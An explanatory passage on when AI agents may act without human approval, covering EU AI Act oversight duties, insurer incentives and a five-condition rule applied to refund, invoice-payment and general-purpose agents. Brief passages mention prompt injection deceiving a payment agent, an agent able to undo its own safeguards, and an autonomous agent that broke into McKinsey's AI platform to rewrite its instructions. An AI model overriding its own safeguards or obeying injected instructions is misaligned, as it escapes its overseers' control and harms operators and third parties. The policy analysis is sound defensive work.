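The European Union will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems whether or not anyone insures them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under *Article 26*, a company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

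Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Someone who watches the system and can intervene might be enough in some cases. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

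These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

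The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. A refund agent would probably fall outside the list. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the classification depends on a system's purpose and how a company uses it. A chatbot that answers employees' general questions is treated differently from one that ranks job applicants.

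### Making an insurer's approval informative

Suppose half of the agents that companies submit to insurers are safe enough to work without supervision. If insurers accept 90% of the safe agents and 60% of the unsafe ones, an accepted agent has a 60% chance of being safe, only slightly better than the original 50%. If they still accept 90% of the safe agents but only 10% of the unsafe ones, the chance rises to 90%. Several changes could move insurers closer to the second case.

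The policy should name the agent, its permissions and the actions it may take without approval, so that the insurer has to consider them. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurance regulators set a deadline for insurers to end silent AI cover, after which an insurer could no longer cover an agent by accident.

Whoever approves the agent should bear a substantial share of the losses. Suppose a firm that sells policies on behalf of other insurers earns a 15% commission on the retailer's $12,600 premium, or $1,890. If the refund agent's yearly chance of failure is 6% instead of 2%, expected claims exceed the premium by $14,400. A firm that bore 10% of that shortfall would lose $1,440, which is less than its commission, so it would still profit from selling the policy. If it bore 20%, its $2,880 loss would exceed the commission.

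The auditor's pay should not depend on the sale of the policy. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, few if any of them accredited by the national accreditation body. Accreditation would help, and an outside body could also assign and pay the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment. The insurer would still set the price, but it could not win customers by choosing a lenient auditor.

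Researchers could use shared incident data to check how well insurers judged agents' risks. Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, as American securities rules do for cyberattacks, and to set up an anonymous database for voluntary reports, like NASA's for aviation. Insurers could also report which agents they accepted or refused, and on what terms. Researchers could then compare the harm that accepted and refused agents later caused. Refused agents that never ran unsupervised would be missing from the comparison, so some of the evidence would have to come from tests.

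Approval should lapse when the model or its permissions change. The retailer's payment system could store a digital fingerprint of the approved model version, instructions and tools, and send every refund to a clerk if the fingerprint no longer matched. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions might require only a quick retest, while a new foundation model would require a period of supervised work. The retailer would also have to keep someone available to supervise, or pause refunds until it found someone.

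### One rule for three agents

One rule could combine these conditions. An agent may take an action without a person's approval if:

1. No law requires a person to approve it.
2. Controls outside the agent limit the worst loss it could cause before someone stops it.
3. The company's insurance and its own assets could pay for that loss, including harm to outsiders.
4. The insurance policy names this version of the agent, its permissions and the unsupervised action.
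5. An independent auditor has tested the agent and the controls.

If the agent stops meeting any of these conditions, a person must approve its actions again or the agent must stop. If the worst loss is more than the company and its insurer could pay, a public authority must decide whether the agent may act without supervision.

#### Small refunds

The refund agent keeps its caps of $200 per refund and $5,000 a day. The retailer now holds each refund for 24 hours so an employee can cancel it. The agent can open only the order it is working on, which stops a fraudster from extracting the whole customer list. Someone checks a random sample of refunds every week.

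Suppose a misreading of the returns policy could escape those checks for eight weeks at most. The worst overpayment would be $280,000. The retailer would pay the $50,000 deductible and the insurer would pay the remaining $230,000, well within the $1 million limit. The insurer could lose enough to have reason to assess the agent carefully, so its decision can determine whether the agent may send these refunds alone.

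With better controls, the insurer's opinion would matter less. If the weekly check always caught the misreading, the worst overpayment would be $35,000. That is below the $50,000 deductible, so the insurer would pay nothing and the retailer could reasonably decide without it.

Wrongly refused refunds need a separate safeguard because they cost the insurer nothing. The simplest safeguard lets the agent approve refunds on its own but sends every refusal to a clerk.

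#### Payments to suppliers

A manufacturer uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices against orders and pay them. The invoices range from $200 to $600,000. A fraudster might send a forged invoice, or an email claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account. The manufacturer has $1 million of insurance cover, which two large fraudulent payments could exceed in an afternoon.

Insurance is a poor guide to which payments a person should check. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a $15 phone call to the supplier would catch 90% of the frauds. The call prevents an expected loss of $540 on a $600,000 invoice, but only $1.80 on a $2,000 one. The call is worth making for invoices above about $17,000, though the manufacturer would have little reason to make it if fully insured.

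Under the rule, the agent could pay invoices of up to $15,000 without human approval, to a maximum of $100,000 a day, if a person had already verified the supplier's bank account. A person would approve larger payments and any change of account. If the manufacturer checked the agent's payments every five working days, at most $500,000 in unsupervised payments would be at risk.

Here the insurer can inform the decision but can't settle it. It may have seen payment fraud at many companies and know which controls prevent it, and its premium gives the manufacturer a price for the remaining risk. But the manufacturer needs to check that the policy covers payments the agent makes after an outsider deceives it, since an insurer might exclude prompt injection.

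#### A general-purpose agent

Suppose the software company replaces its update agent with a general-purpose one that can read email, edit code, open accounts and send updates to customers' computers. The agent has no fixed list of tasks, so an insurer has little to compare it with. Its permissions may also let it undo its own safeguards. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that broke into the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform within two hours and gained the ability to rewrite the instructions that governed the platform's AI. The software company would have to keep its agent's limits in a system that the agent can't change.

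The larger problem is that a faulty update could still cause $10 billion of harm, and the company's $50 million of insurance and $200 million of assets could pay for only 2.5% of it. The hospitals and airlines that would bear the rest have no say in the policy, so a public authority has to decide for them whether the agent may send updates without approval. The authority would learn very little from the premium, because it doesn't include a charge for most of the harm.

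The authority could allow unsupervised updates on the condition that the company first sends each one to 1% of its customers and waits a day. The company would have to choose customers who together would bear no more than 1% of the possible harm. If a fault became obvious within that day, the worst loss would fall to about $100 million. The company and its insurer could pay that between them, so the insurer's judgment would be useful for faults of that kind. A fault that stayed hidden for a week would still reach all customers, so the authority might insist on human approval for updates to hospitals.

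A government would need its own engineers to make these decisions. Trout accepts that successful private regulation could discourage governments from building that expertise, though he thinks the two can also support each other.

Not every general-purpose agent needs a public authority's permission to work unsupervised. A small design studio could let an agent work freely on the studio's files, keep backups the agent can't reach, and risk little beyond its own work. The studio could make that decision itself, with or without insurance. But if it were in the EU and began using a new agent to rank job applicants after 2 December 2027, it would have to provide human oversight, even if an insurer would cover the agent without it.
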